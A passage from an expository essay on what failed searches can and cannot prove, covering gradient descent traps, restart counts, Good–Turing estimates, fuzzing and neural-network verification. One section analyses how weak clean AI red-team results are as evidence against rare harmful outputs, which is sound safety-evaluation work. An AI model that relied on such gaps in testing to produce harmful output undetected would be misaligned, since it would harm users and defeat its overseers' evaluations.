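With some step sizes, gradient descent can settle at the false minimum but not at the solution. It can settle at a minimum only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the curvature there, which is the rate at which the slope changes. The curvature of L is 8.2 at the solution and about 7.0 at the false minimum, so the limits are 0.244 and 0.287. With a step size of 0.26, which lies between these limits, a run from −0.9 ends up alternating between about −0.85 and −1.10, where the losses are about 0.08 and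 0.05. The run stays close to the solution but never meets the threshold of 0.01.

Dong and colleagues compared search methods on the problem of choosing how much stock to order at a time. The objective is steep to the left of the minimum and very flat to the right. Their usual starting points were already close to the best value, so they ran the methods again from deliberately poor ones. From a small starting value, the gradient search could jump over the minimum onto the flat part and then move back in tiny steps. It was the only method that did not beat random search.

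A gradient search can also stall at the edge of the search space. On a test problem with 40 variables, Dong and colleagues' search sometimes reached the boundary at a point where the slope led outside. Their program moved any candidate that left the space back to the boundary, so the search could get stuck there.

### An objective that misleads

A search can also lower its objective but miss the behaviour if it uses a *surrogate objective*, an easier quantity that stands in for the behaviour. The sum of squared errors for the small two-input network is an example. A network with four errors of 0.4 has a higher sum (0.64) than a network with three errors of 0 and one of 0.6 (0.36), but only the first gets every answer right. A search that moves from the first network to the second lowers its objective and loses the behaviour. Checking each candidate for the behaviour itself would identify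 the first network as a solution before the search moves on.

Allen and colleagues used a neural network as a surrogate for a conventional physics simulator. On the water-tool tasks, the surrogate slightly overestimated the scores of the designs it led to. They evaluated the final designs in the conventional simulator, which would expose a design that only seemed to work. This check cannot recover a good design that the surrogate scored too low, because the search would have moved away from it.

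The conventional simulator also had a flaw. In designs with many separate parts, water sometimes got stuck in one gap but flowed through others of similar size. A search that relied on this simulator could therefore reject a good design.

Sometimes the arithmetic breaks down. Standard double-precision numbers go up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and the runaway search from x = 8 exceeds that on its eighth step. After that, the program is computing with "infinity" or "not a number", and later steps cannot recover a usable number. Dong and colleagues left one method out of their results for a production-line problem because some of its runs had numerical problems. They could not explain why their gradient search did so badly on a toll-road problem.

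### How hard the problem is in theory

Some failures happen because the problem is hard, and better settings would not fix them. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studIes how hard it is to find any point where gradient descent stops, whether or not that point is a solution. Its theorem makes these assumptions.

- The search space is bounded and has flat sides. A square is enough.
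- The objective is smooth, and there is a known limit on how fast its value and its slope can change.
- The searcher has explicit instructions for computing both the value and the slope.
- The search stops when the next step would improve the objective by less than a tolerance ε, or would move the candidate by no more than ε.

Under these assumptions a stopping point always exists, because the objective has a lowest point somewhere in the bounded space. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a stopping point is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. This means that the problem is in the class and that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. (A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.) PLS covers searches for a candidate that no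 neighbouring candidate improves on. PPAD includes the search for equilibria in games, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists believe that neither PPAD nor PLS has a fast method for all its problems. The theorem is therefore strong evidence, though not proof, that gradient descent's stopping points are hard to find in the worst case.

The difficulty appears only at very high precision. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵⁰ takes only a few dozen characters to write down, and a fast method would have to reach it without a huge increase in running time. Gradient descent is fast for much coarser tolerances. According to a *Quanta Magazine* article reprinted by Columbia Engineering, doubling the precision might, for example, quadruple the running time. At that rate, each extra decimal digit would make the search take 100 times as long. The article adds that gradient descent remains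 as effective as ever for most uses.

*Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko, 2020) extended the result to polynomials of degree 5 in many variables, so the hard objectives need not be unusual.

The theorem is most relevant to runs that exhaust their budget before they converge, since a false minimum counts as a stopping point. For runs that converge to a false minimum, older results that Fearnley and colleagues cite are more informative. No fast method can find even a local minimum of every such objective unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for thousands of problems that most computer scientists think have none. Even checking whether a given point is a local minimum can be hard. All these results concern the worst case, so they do not give the detection probability for any particular objective.

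### Landscapes without traps

Some nonconvex landscapes have no false minima, so a failed search on one is much stronger evidence that no solution exists. Changing the 0.1 in L to 0.6 produces such a landscape. The slope becomes 2(x + 1)(2x² − 2x + 0.6), and the last factor is never below 0.1, so the slope is zero only at the solution, x = −1. The surface is still nonconvex, because it bends downwards around x = 0, but it no longer has a second valley. With a step size of 0.01, every start between −2 and 2 leads to the solution. The same is true for a sum of 20 such terms. With the original L, only about one start in 620,000 succeeds for a sum of that size.

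Suppose an engineer can prove that an objective equals this new function plus an unknown constant. A run converges at x = −1 with a value of 0.3. The slope is zero nowhere else, so 0.3 is the lowest value, and no candidate can meet a threshold of 0.01. One run is enough to show this because the engineer had already proved the objective's shape.

The product objective (xy − 1)² has no false minima either. Its slope is zero only at solutions and at the saddle in the middle, so with small enough steps, gradient descent reaches a solution from almost every starting point. Ashida and Sagawa recommend gradient methods as the first choice wherever local traps are negligible, because they usually reach the global optimum faster there. A failure is strong evidence of impossibility only if the researcher has reason to believe that the traps are negligible. A smooth run into a minimum is not such a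 reason, because the run that converged at 0.947 on the original L was also smooth.

### A method that can fail on an easy landscape

Some search methods can stall before reaching the bottom, even when the landscape has only one valley. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Non-convergence Analysis of Probabilistic Direct Search*, proved this for a method that uses no gradients.

1. Draw m directions at random.
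2. Compute the objective one step away in each direction.
3. If one of these points lowers the objective by enough, move there and multiply the step length by γ, which is at least 1.
4. Otherwise stay put and multiply the step length by θ, which is between 0 and 1.

The step length can shrink too quickly. Huang and Zhang's result is for *convex* objectives, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. On such an objective, a random direction fails to lead downhill about half the time, so all m directions in a round fail with probability 1/2ᵐ. In their example, m = 2, a successful round multiplies the step length by γ = 1.5, and a failed round multiplies it by θ = 0.25. At best, three rounds in four succeed, and four such rounds multiply the step length by 1.5³ × 0.25, or about 0.84. Steps that keep shrinking at this rate cover a limited total distance, which may be less than the distance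 to the minimum. With m = 3, up to seven rounds in eight succeed, and eight such rounds multiply the step length by about 4.3, so it can recover after failures.

Huang and Zhang ran the two-direction version 10,000 times on the sum of the squares of two numbers. Each run started 10 units from the minimum with a step length of 1. Many runs ended far from the minimum.

Their theorem assumes that the objective is convex, that the search does not start at a minimum, and that it draws its directions independently and uniformly from all possible directions. If m is less than log₂(1 − log θ / log γ), or if γ = 1, the search has a positive probability of staying away from the minimum forever. An earlier theorem covers values of m above that limit when γ is greater than 1. It assumes that the objective has a lower bound and a slope that changes at a limited rate, but not that the objective is convex.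 Under these conditions, a search that runs forever will, with probability 1, reach points where the slope is arbitrarily close to zero. With the example's settings, the limit is about 2.14, so two directions are too few and three are enough.

A frozen run can look like a converged one because its steps have become too small to matter. The slope distinguishes them. For this objective, it is 10 at five units from the minimum and zero at the minimum. On any convex objective, a point with zero slope is the lowest point, whichever method found it. If the objective there is still above the threshold, then, barring rounding error, no witness exists.

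## How much searching would be enough?

Researchers who cannot rule out false minima usually rerun the search from many random starting points. The number of restarts needed depends on p, the share of starting points that lead to a solution. That number is easy to calculate if p is known, but researchers almost never know this share, so they have to work out from the failed runs how large p could still be.

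### When the success rate is known

As before, if a solution exists, n independent restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to the sum of d copies of L, the two-valley function from the last section, with random starts between −2 and 2 in every coordinate.

| Coordinates d | Chance p that one restart succeeds | Chance that 1,000 restarts all fail | Restarts for a 95% chance of success |
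|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | almost 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.036 | almost 0 | 83 |
| 10 | 0.00127 | 28% | about 2,360 |
| 15 | 0.000045 | 96% | about 66,400 |
| 20 | 0.0000016 | 99.8% | about 1.87 million |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. Each extra coordinate almost doubles the number of restarts. A thousand restarts are far more than enough for five coordinates but nearly useless for twenty.

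The average number of restarts needed, 1/p, is a poor guide to how many to run. With ten coordinates, the average is 789, but a search that stops after 789 restarts still fails 37% of the time.

Few researchers calculate how many restarts to use, according to *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026). The k-means++ algorithm sorts data into groups and often gets stuck in local minima. Studies typically restart it 10, 20, 50 or 100 times without explaining why, and use the same number for easy and hard data sets. De Amorim describes one alternative, a rule by Corominas that starts from the smallest success rate the researcher would regret missing. The formula above requires 299 restarts for a 95% chance of catching anything that at least 1% of restarts would find.

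### The rule of three

Suppose that n restarts have all failed. A large p would make this unlikely, so the failures limit how large p can plausibly be. The usual limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. After 1,000 failures the limit is about 0.3%. The approximation is rougher for small n. After 10 failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 26%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can give 1% as the upper limit for its rate.

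The rule puts an upper limit on the share of starting points that lead to a solution, but it does not show whether a solution exists. For example, a thousand failures on the ten-coordinate sum give a limit of 0.3%. The true share is 0.127%, so the limit is correct and a solution exists. With a single copy of L and starts between 0.1 and 2, every run ends in the false valley, so the true share is zero. The limit of 0.3% is correct again, although there is still a solution at x = −1.

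The same caution applies in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no recorded cases of a side effect does not show that the treatment never causes it. Reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they followed and for how long.

The "95%" in the rule means that if the true share were above the limit, the chance of n straight failures would be below 5%. It does not mean that the share has a 95% probability of being below the limit, which would require a prior, a set of probabilities for p before the search. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when an event has not yet occurred. After 1,000 failures, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives the next restart a 1 in 1,002 chance of success. Another standard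 choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. Both priors assign zero probability to p being exactly 0, so neither can support the conclusion that no solution exists. To reach that conclusion, the researcher has to assign a separate probability to nonexistence, as in the earlier calculation with P and q.

### Minima that no run has reached

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, but the runs also show where each search ended. If the searches keep ending at the same few minima, there may be few others left to find.

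Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1985), in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, turned this idea into formulas. They assume that the starts cover the search space evenly. They also treat every possible number of minima as equally likely beforehand, and likewise every way of dividing the space among the basins. If n runs have reached w different minima, then:

- the estimated total number of minima is w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2);
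- the estimated share of the space in basins not yet reached is w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1));
- the probability that no minimum remains unfound is the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w.

Suppose 100 runs have reached 5 different minima. The estimated total is 5 × 99/93, or about 5.32. The estimated unseen share is 30/9,900, or about 0.30%, which is also the chance that the next run reaches a new minimum. The probability that all the minima have turned up is

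(98/100) × (97/101) × (96/102) × (95/103) × (94/104) ≈ 0.74

So there is about a one in four chance that at least one minimum has not been found, even though the next run is very unlikely to find it.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea attributed to Alan Turing, approximates the chance that the next run will reach a new minimum. It equals the number of minima that exactly one run has reached, divided by n, and needs no assumptions about the number or size of the basins. To see why it works, pick one of the n runs at random and treat it as the next run. Its minimum is new if none of the other runs reached it, and the chance of picking such a run is exactly the Good–Turing fraction.

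The two methods can give different estimates. If 100 runs reach five minima 20 times each, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is 0. If one minimum accounts for 96 runs and the other four for one run each, the estimate is 4%. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives 0.30% in both cases, because it uses only the number of runs and the number of distinct minima found. The second pattern suggests a landscape with many small basins, so the higher estimate is more believable there. But the Good–Turing estimate is unreliable after few runs, as de Amorim notes.

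On the ten-coordinate sum, about 375 of 1,000 restarts would end at a minimum that no other run reached. The estimated chance that the next run finds a new minimum is therefore about 38%, a sign that the search is far from complete. With 20 coordinates, almost every run ends at a new minimum.

Neither method can detect that the starts have missed the right region. After 1,000 runs on a single copy of L from starts between 0.1 and 2, all ending at 0.947, the Good–Turing estimate is 0. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives a 99.8% probability that this is the only minimum, but it assumes that the starts cover the whole space, which these do not.

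### When to stop

One stopping rule ends the search when the estimated number of minima exceeds the number found, w, by no more than 0.5. Under Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula, this requires 2w² + 3w + 2 runs. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) applies the rule to a search for places where an atom can settle in the gaps of a crystal. There were six such places, so the rule would stop a random search after 92 runs. About a third of such searches would have missed at least one of them by then. The formula gives only a 63% probability that six minima found in 92 runs are all there are.

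The required number of runs grows with the square of the number of minima. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) gives this as a reason why such rules are inefficient on complicated landscapes. The ten-coordinate sum has 1,024 minima, so the rule would need about 2.1 million runs. Only one of those minima is a solution, and 2,360 runs have a 95% chance of finding it. A rule for finding every minimum therefore requires many more runs than a researcher is likely to need to find a single witness.

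Boender and Rinnooy Kan also tested four stopping rules that balance the harm of missing minima against the effort of further runs. On a standard test function with ten minima, three of the rules stopped the search before it found the last one, and the fourth let it run about twice as long as necessary.

Another common signal is that the best result has stopped improving. This is weak evidence, because improvements become rare even when much better solutions remain. Before r independent runs start, each is equally likely to end up as the single best, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is at most 1/r. De Amorim shows that a search that has made 1,000 restarts without finding the lowest point would therefore need more than 2,718 in total before it could expect one further improvement.

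De Amorim's stopping rule combines this bound with the Good–Turing estimate and a third bound, based on how often runs have repeated the best result. With a tolerance of 5%, it always stops by the 40th restart. On 34 real data sets it used a median of 32 restarts, and the median result was 0.002% worse than the best that any method found. A near-best answer is usually good enough for grouping data, but on the ten-coordinate sum, 40 restarts would have only about a 5% chance of finding the solution.

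### Unseen behaviours in software testing

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate when they have found no security vulnerabilities. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecological survey, in which each input is like an animal caught in a forest and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, is like a species. If no vulnerability has appeared so far, the first one would be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability is no higher than the chance that it shows any new behaviour. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance of new behaviour.

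Even a tiny chance that an input is dangerous can matter. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants this chance to be at most one in 100 million. At the time, Google's testing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or nearly 200 billion per project. At that rate, a project that just met the client's limit would still get almost 2,000 dangerous inputs a day.

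The estimate also applies only to searches like the one that produced it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits it to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. In the program with the hidden twelve-letter password, a million random guesses all produce the same refusal, so there is only one species and the Good–Turing estimate is 0. The rule of three gives a more cautious upper limit of about three in a million, but neither figure applies to an attacker who knows the password and needs only one attempt.

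Many fuzzers also break the assumption of independent trials, because they build new inputs by modifying earlier ones that produced interesting behaviour. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with one such fuzzer, for a total of 8.2 months of running time, and found that the estimates' errors shrank over time. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing species-counting methods on artificial programs whose reachable code is already known, because nobody can determine which code is reachable in real programs just by analysing it.

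### Ten thousand starts in 29 dimensions

Even a large number of starting points can cover very little of a space with many dimensions. In the optimagic tutorial's example, a million evenly spaced trials are 0.1% of each parameter's range apart when there are two parameters, but 25% apart when there are ten.

In *Optimal experiment selection for parameter estimation in biological differential equation models*, Transtrum and Qiu (2012) searched three models of gene regulation, with 29, 35 and 49 unknown parameters, using 10,000 random starts per search. If these starts formed a regular grid, the smallest model would have 10,000^(1/29), or about 1.37, points along each axis, and the largest only 1.21. Even two points per axis would require about 537 million starts in 29 dimensions and 563 trillion in 49.

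Yet the searches worked. About 20% of the starts reached a minimum, and 90% to 99% of those minima, depending on the model, fitted the data to within experimental error. Most of the other starts failed because the equation solver broke down at extreme parameter values. Transtrum and Qiu concluded that one long, narrow basin probably dominates each landscape. So many starts led into it that the searches did not need to cover the space densely. The number of starts needed depends on the share that lead to a solution, which can be large even in a space with many dimensions.

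Transtrum and Qiu also expected that their search would have revealed many separate minima if the models had them. This expectation is reasonable for minima with large basins, but a search can easily miss small basins. Even a region that spans 80% of the range on every axis contains only 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.002%, of a 49-dimensional space. The chance that ten thousand random starts would all miss it is about 84%.

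### Clean results from AI red teams

The same calculations apply to tests of AI models. In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much can be concluded when they get none. It is a preprint from a company's research group, APIsec Research Labs. Its mathematics is simple enough to check easily, but the harm rates in its examples are assumed.

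AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a model produces harmful output for one prompt in a thousand, the chance that none of the 520 produces any is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. A test with no harmful outputs still puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, in line with the rule of three.

To measure how strong the evidence is, Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate with an acceptable rate half as large. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. The table gives the same comparison for other rates.

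| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance of a clean result from 520 prompts at that rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur calculates that, if 100,000 prompts is the largest practical test, a clean result can halve the odds only for rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, developers would need another kind of evidence.

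These ratios compare two models that both sometimes cause harm. To ask whether a model can produce a certain output at all, we need to compare a nonzero rate with a rate of zero. For a rate of one in a thousand compared with zero, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.594, so it is still only weak evidence that the model can't produce the output.

Kaur extends the analysis to skilled attackers who adapt their prompts as they go. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. With fixed prompts at the 0.1% and 0.05% rates, it would take about 4,400 failures to reach the same ratio. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence either way. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough without *discrimination*,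 the difference between the two success rates. (These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.) If the safe alternative is that no witness exists, a search cannot find a genuine one, so the success rate against safe models is zero and discrimination equals the success rate against unsafe models.

All these numbers depend on assumptions that real tests can break. Kaur assumes a fixed rule for judging outputs and roughly independent trials. An adaptive campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. Test sets also often contain many variations on the same prompt. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide only about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts. And a clean result bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test, so users who ask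 different things could see a much higher rate.

Researchers can measure a test's sensitivity and still misjudge how large the test needs to be. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies tests for whether a model saw exam questions during training. The researchers first measured how well each detector separated questions the model had seen from those it had not. They then used a standard formula to calculate how many questions they would need to detect a given fraction of seen ones. The detectors' measured performance mostly carried over to new questions, but the calculated sample sizes failed in all nine cases that passed the researchers' validity checks. Simulating the whole test in advance gave sample sizes that worked.

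## What would prove that a behaviour is impossible?

A proof of impossibility has to cover candidates that no search has tried, so it must use something known about the problem, such as the formula for the objective, the structure of a network, or the fact that there are only finitely many candidates.

### Two failed runs with the same record

Suppose one objective is the sum of 20 copies of the two-valley function L, and a second objective is that sum plus 0.1. Both have a success threshold of 0.01. Only the first objective has a witness, with every coordinate at −1.

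The two objectives differ only by a constant, so their slopes are the same, and gradient descent from the same start visits exactly the same points on both. A typical run, with ten coordinates in the wrong valley, stalls at 3.90 on the first objective and 4.00 on the second, and neither number is enough to tell whether a solution exists. Even a thousand random restarts would almost certainly all fail on both, so those failures would be almost no evidence about which objective was searched.

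Each copy of L is (x + 1)² multiplied by (x − 1)² + 0.1, and neither factor is ever negative, so the second objective is at least 0.1. This bound holds for every value of every coordinate, so it proves that a lower value is impossible. Anyone can check the algebra without running a search.

A *lower bound* is a number that the objective cannot go below. A lower bound above the threshold proves that no witness exists. For the first objective, the same algebra gives a lower bound of 0, which is below the threshold, so the attempted proof, like a failed search, leaves open whether a witness exists.

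### Trying every candidate

If there are few enough candidates, a program can test them all. For example, the earlier task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 can be given to a single unit instead of a network. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b must be whole numbers from −3 to 3, there are 7³, or 343, candidates. A program that tests each one on the four input pairs will find that none gets all four right.

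That result does not cover a weight of 0.5. Allowing any 32-bit pattern for each number would give 2⁹⁶ candidates, far too many to test.

### Adding inequalities until they contradict each other

Algebra can rule out all the weights at once. The simplest case is a search for a number x that is at most 1 and at least 2. Write the two conditions as

x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false whatever x is, so no such number exists.

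*Farkas's lemma* extends this to any list of linear inequalities. The list has no solution exactly when we can multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number, add the results, and get "0 ≤ a negative number". In symbols, Ax ≤ c has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀc < 0. In the example above, both multipliers are 1. Every linear system therefore has either a solution or a list of multipliers proving that there is none, and we can check whichever one we are given.

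The single unit has to satisfy four inequalities, one for each input pair:

- b ≤ 0
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0
- w₁ + b > 0
- w₂ + b > 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works, whether or not they are whole numbers.

With linear constraints, a failed search can supply a proof of impossibility. For example, gradient descent on the sum of the squared violations of x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 settles at x = 1.5, where each constraint is violated by 0.5. Multiplying x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 by these violations and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no x satisfies both constraints. This works for every unsolvable linear system, because the gradient is zero at the minimum, which means that the left-hand sides cancel when weighted by the violations. A run that stalls on a nonconvex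 problem gives no such proof.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* is a complete method for many nonlinear objectives. It splits the search space into pieces and tries to prove that none of them contains the behaviour, using bounds on the objective over each piece. One way to get these bounds is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 1 and 2, then 4x³ is between 4 and 32.

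1. Take a range of candidates and compute a lower bound on the objective over the whole range.
2. If the bound is above the threshold, discard the range, because it cannot contain a witness.
3. Otherwise, test the midpoint. If it meets the threshold, it is a witness and the search is over.
4. If it doesn't, split the range in two and start again with each half.

When no ranges are left, the method has proved that there is no witness.

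The first example of gradient descent used the objective 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32 with a threshold of 1. A run from x = 2 settled at x = 1, where the objective is 27. That run could not show whether there was a witness between 0 and 2, but branch and bound determines this in five steps. For each range, the table shows the sum of the smallest possible values of the terms.

| Range of x | 3x⁴ | 4x³ | −12x² | Lower bound, including the 32 | Action |
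|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | −48 | −16 | split |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −12 | 20 | discard |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 4 | −48 | −9 | split |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 | 4 | −27 | 12 | discard |
| 1.5 to 2 | 15.2 | 13.5 | −48 | 12.7 | discard |

The three discarded ranges cover everything from 0 to 2, so together they form a certificate. The first midpoint between −4 and 0 is −2, which is a witness.

The bounds are lower than the true minimum of 27 because interval arithmetic takes the worst case of each term separately, even when no single x produces all of them. Splitting reduces this gap, but it takes far more computation when there are many coordinates. Halving a 20-dimensional box along every side produces 1,048,576 smaller boxes. The method can also keep splitting forever if the objective only just touches the threshold at a point it never tests.

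The bound also depends on how the formula is written. For the 20-coordinate sum with 0.1 added, interval arithmetic on the product form of L gives a lower bound of 0.1 without any splitting. If L is multiplied out to x⁴ − 1.9x² + 0.2x + 1.1, each coordinate's lower bound over the range −2 to 2 is −6.9, which is too low to settle the question.

### What a class of models can express

Some proofs rule out a whole class of models. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Stan Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, gives a standard example. One group of points fills a disk, and a second forms a ring around it. A linear rule classifies a point by which side of a straight line it falls on.

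No linear rule can separate a disk from an unbroken ring around it. Such a rule divides the plane with a straight line. A path that starts in the disk and runs parallel to this line never crosses it, so the rule gives every point on the path the same label. The path eventually reaches the ring, so the rule must mislabel either the starting point or the point in the ring.

Birchfield trained a single unit on this problem for 2,000 passes through the data, and it reached 50.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. But a search that tried 61 line positions for each of 2,000 random directions found a line that got 74.2% right. Perfect accuracy was impossible, but it would have been a large error to conclude from the training run that 50% was the limit.

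The training run probably did not get stuck in a false minimum, because it minimised cross-entropy, a penalty that is convex for a single unit and so has no false minima. The points lie almost symmetrically around the centre, so their effects on the weights nearly cancelled out, and the weights shrank towards zero. Near-zero weights give a low penalty on this problem but poor accuracy, so the penalty was a poor measure of the behaviour of interest.

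Birchfield's search over lines used random directions, so 74.2% is only the best value found, although Birchfield calls the search exhaustive and the result the best possible. The true maximum is somewhere between 74.2% and 100%. Straight lines can divide 200 points into two labelled groups in at most 200² − 200 + 2, or 39,802, ways. A complete search would try one line for each way and find the maximum in fewer trials than the 122,000 Birchfield used.

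Birchfield then added a middle layer of *ReLU* units, which output w·x + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and trained the network five times at each width.

| Units in the middle layer | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The averages for two and three units are the same, but one run with three units found a perfect solution. Birchfield concludes from five failed runs with two units that two are too few. Five failures can't prove that, but there is a proof for an unbroken ring.

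1. The network's score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus a constant, and its sign decides the class.
2. A ReLU unit's output never falls when w·x + b rises. For each unit, at least half of all directions of travel therefore push the score towards "disk" or leave it unchanged.
3. In a plane, two such halves always have at least one direction in common.
4. Start at a disk point that the network classifies correctly and walk in that direction. The score never moves towards "ring", but the walk must cross the ring, so the network misclassifies the point where it crosses.

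The argument doesn't apply to three units, because the three halves may have no direction in common. It also requires a ring without gaps. In a finite sample, the walk might pass between two ring points, so two units could conceivably separate some samples.

### Complete verification of neural networks

Programs called *verifiers* apply bounding and splitting to trained networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A common property is local robustness, for example that changing the brightness of each pixel in a given photograph by up to 1/255 never changes the photograph's label. A witness would be an altered photograph that gets a different label.

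A tiny network illustrates the method. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its two ReLU units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, which is inconclusive. If we split the input range at x = 0, the second unit is always 0 in the right half and the first is always 0 in the left half, so the output is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property.

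Modern verifiers use tighter bounds so that they need fewer splits. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so the property follows without any splitting. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same x.

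*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on such problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, and uses gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. A poor result from gradient ascent doesn't invalidate the proof, because every setting it tries gives a valid bound. At worst, the bound is loose and the verifier has to split the problem again.

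The verifiers' verdicts correspond to those of a logic solver: "violated" (with a counterexample), "verified", and "timeout" or "unknown". The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the whole main track and on four of its 24 problem sets.

| Problem set | Problems | Verified | Violated | Not settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
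| Image classifiers with a transformer design (ViT) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained to be easy to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Problems with hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 60 | 14 | 45 | 1 |

Of the 209 problems in the last column, one had a wrong answer. The rest were timeouts, "unknown" verdicts or errors, which the published totals do not separate. In a separate test by the fourth problem set's creator, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems and timed out on 2,994 (5%). The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across six networks.

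The last problem set shows that gradient searches can miss many counterexamples. Its designers, who also built α,β-CROWN, hid counterexamples where they would be hard for standard gradient attacks to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs such an attack before trying to prove the property, found none, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 45. In the ViT set, by contrast, the designers had removed almost every problem where a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of the remaining 200 problems had no counterexample for the attack to find, but it could not determine whether the other 77 had one.

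Another entry, SobolBox, declares a property verified when its search finds no violation. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports "no counterexample" if the range it has found contains no violation. The scorers accepted 204 of these verdicts, which SobolBox's developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". But on 21 problems about image generators, the leading verifiers found 12 violations and SobolBox found only 10. It got two answers wrong, probably because it missed the other two violations.

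A "verified" verdict from a complete method can still be wrong if the program that produced it is faulty. When entrants disagreed, the organisers accepted a "violated" verdict only if it came with a valid counterexample. If nobody had one, the "verified" verdict stood. A verifier called ACT returned "verified" on all 200 ViT problems, 77 more than the overall winner. Its method may be better for these networks, but the set contains so few known counterexamples that it would be unlikely to expose a faulty verifier. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that others could check.

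### A theorem and 10,000 runs

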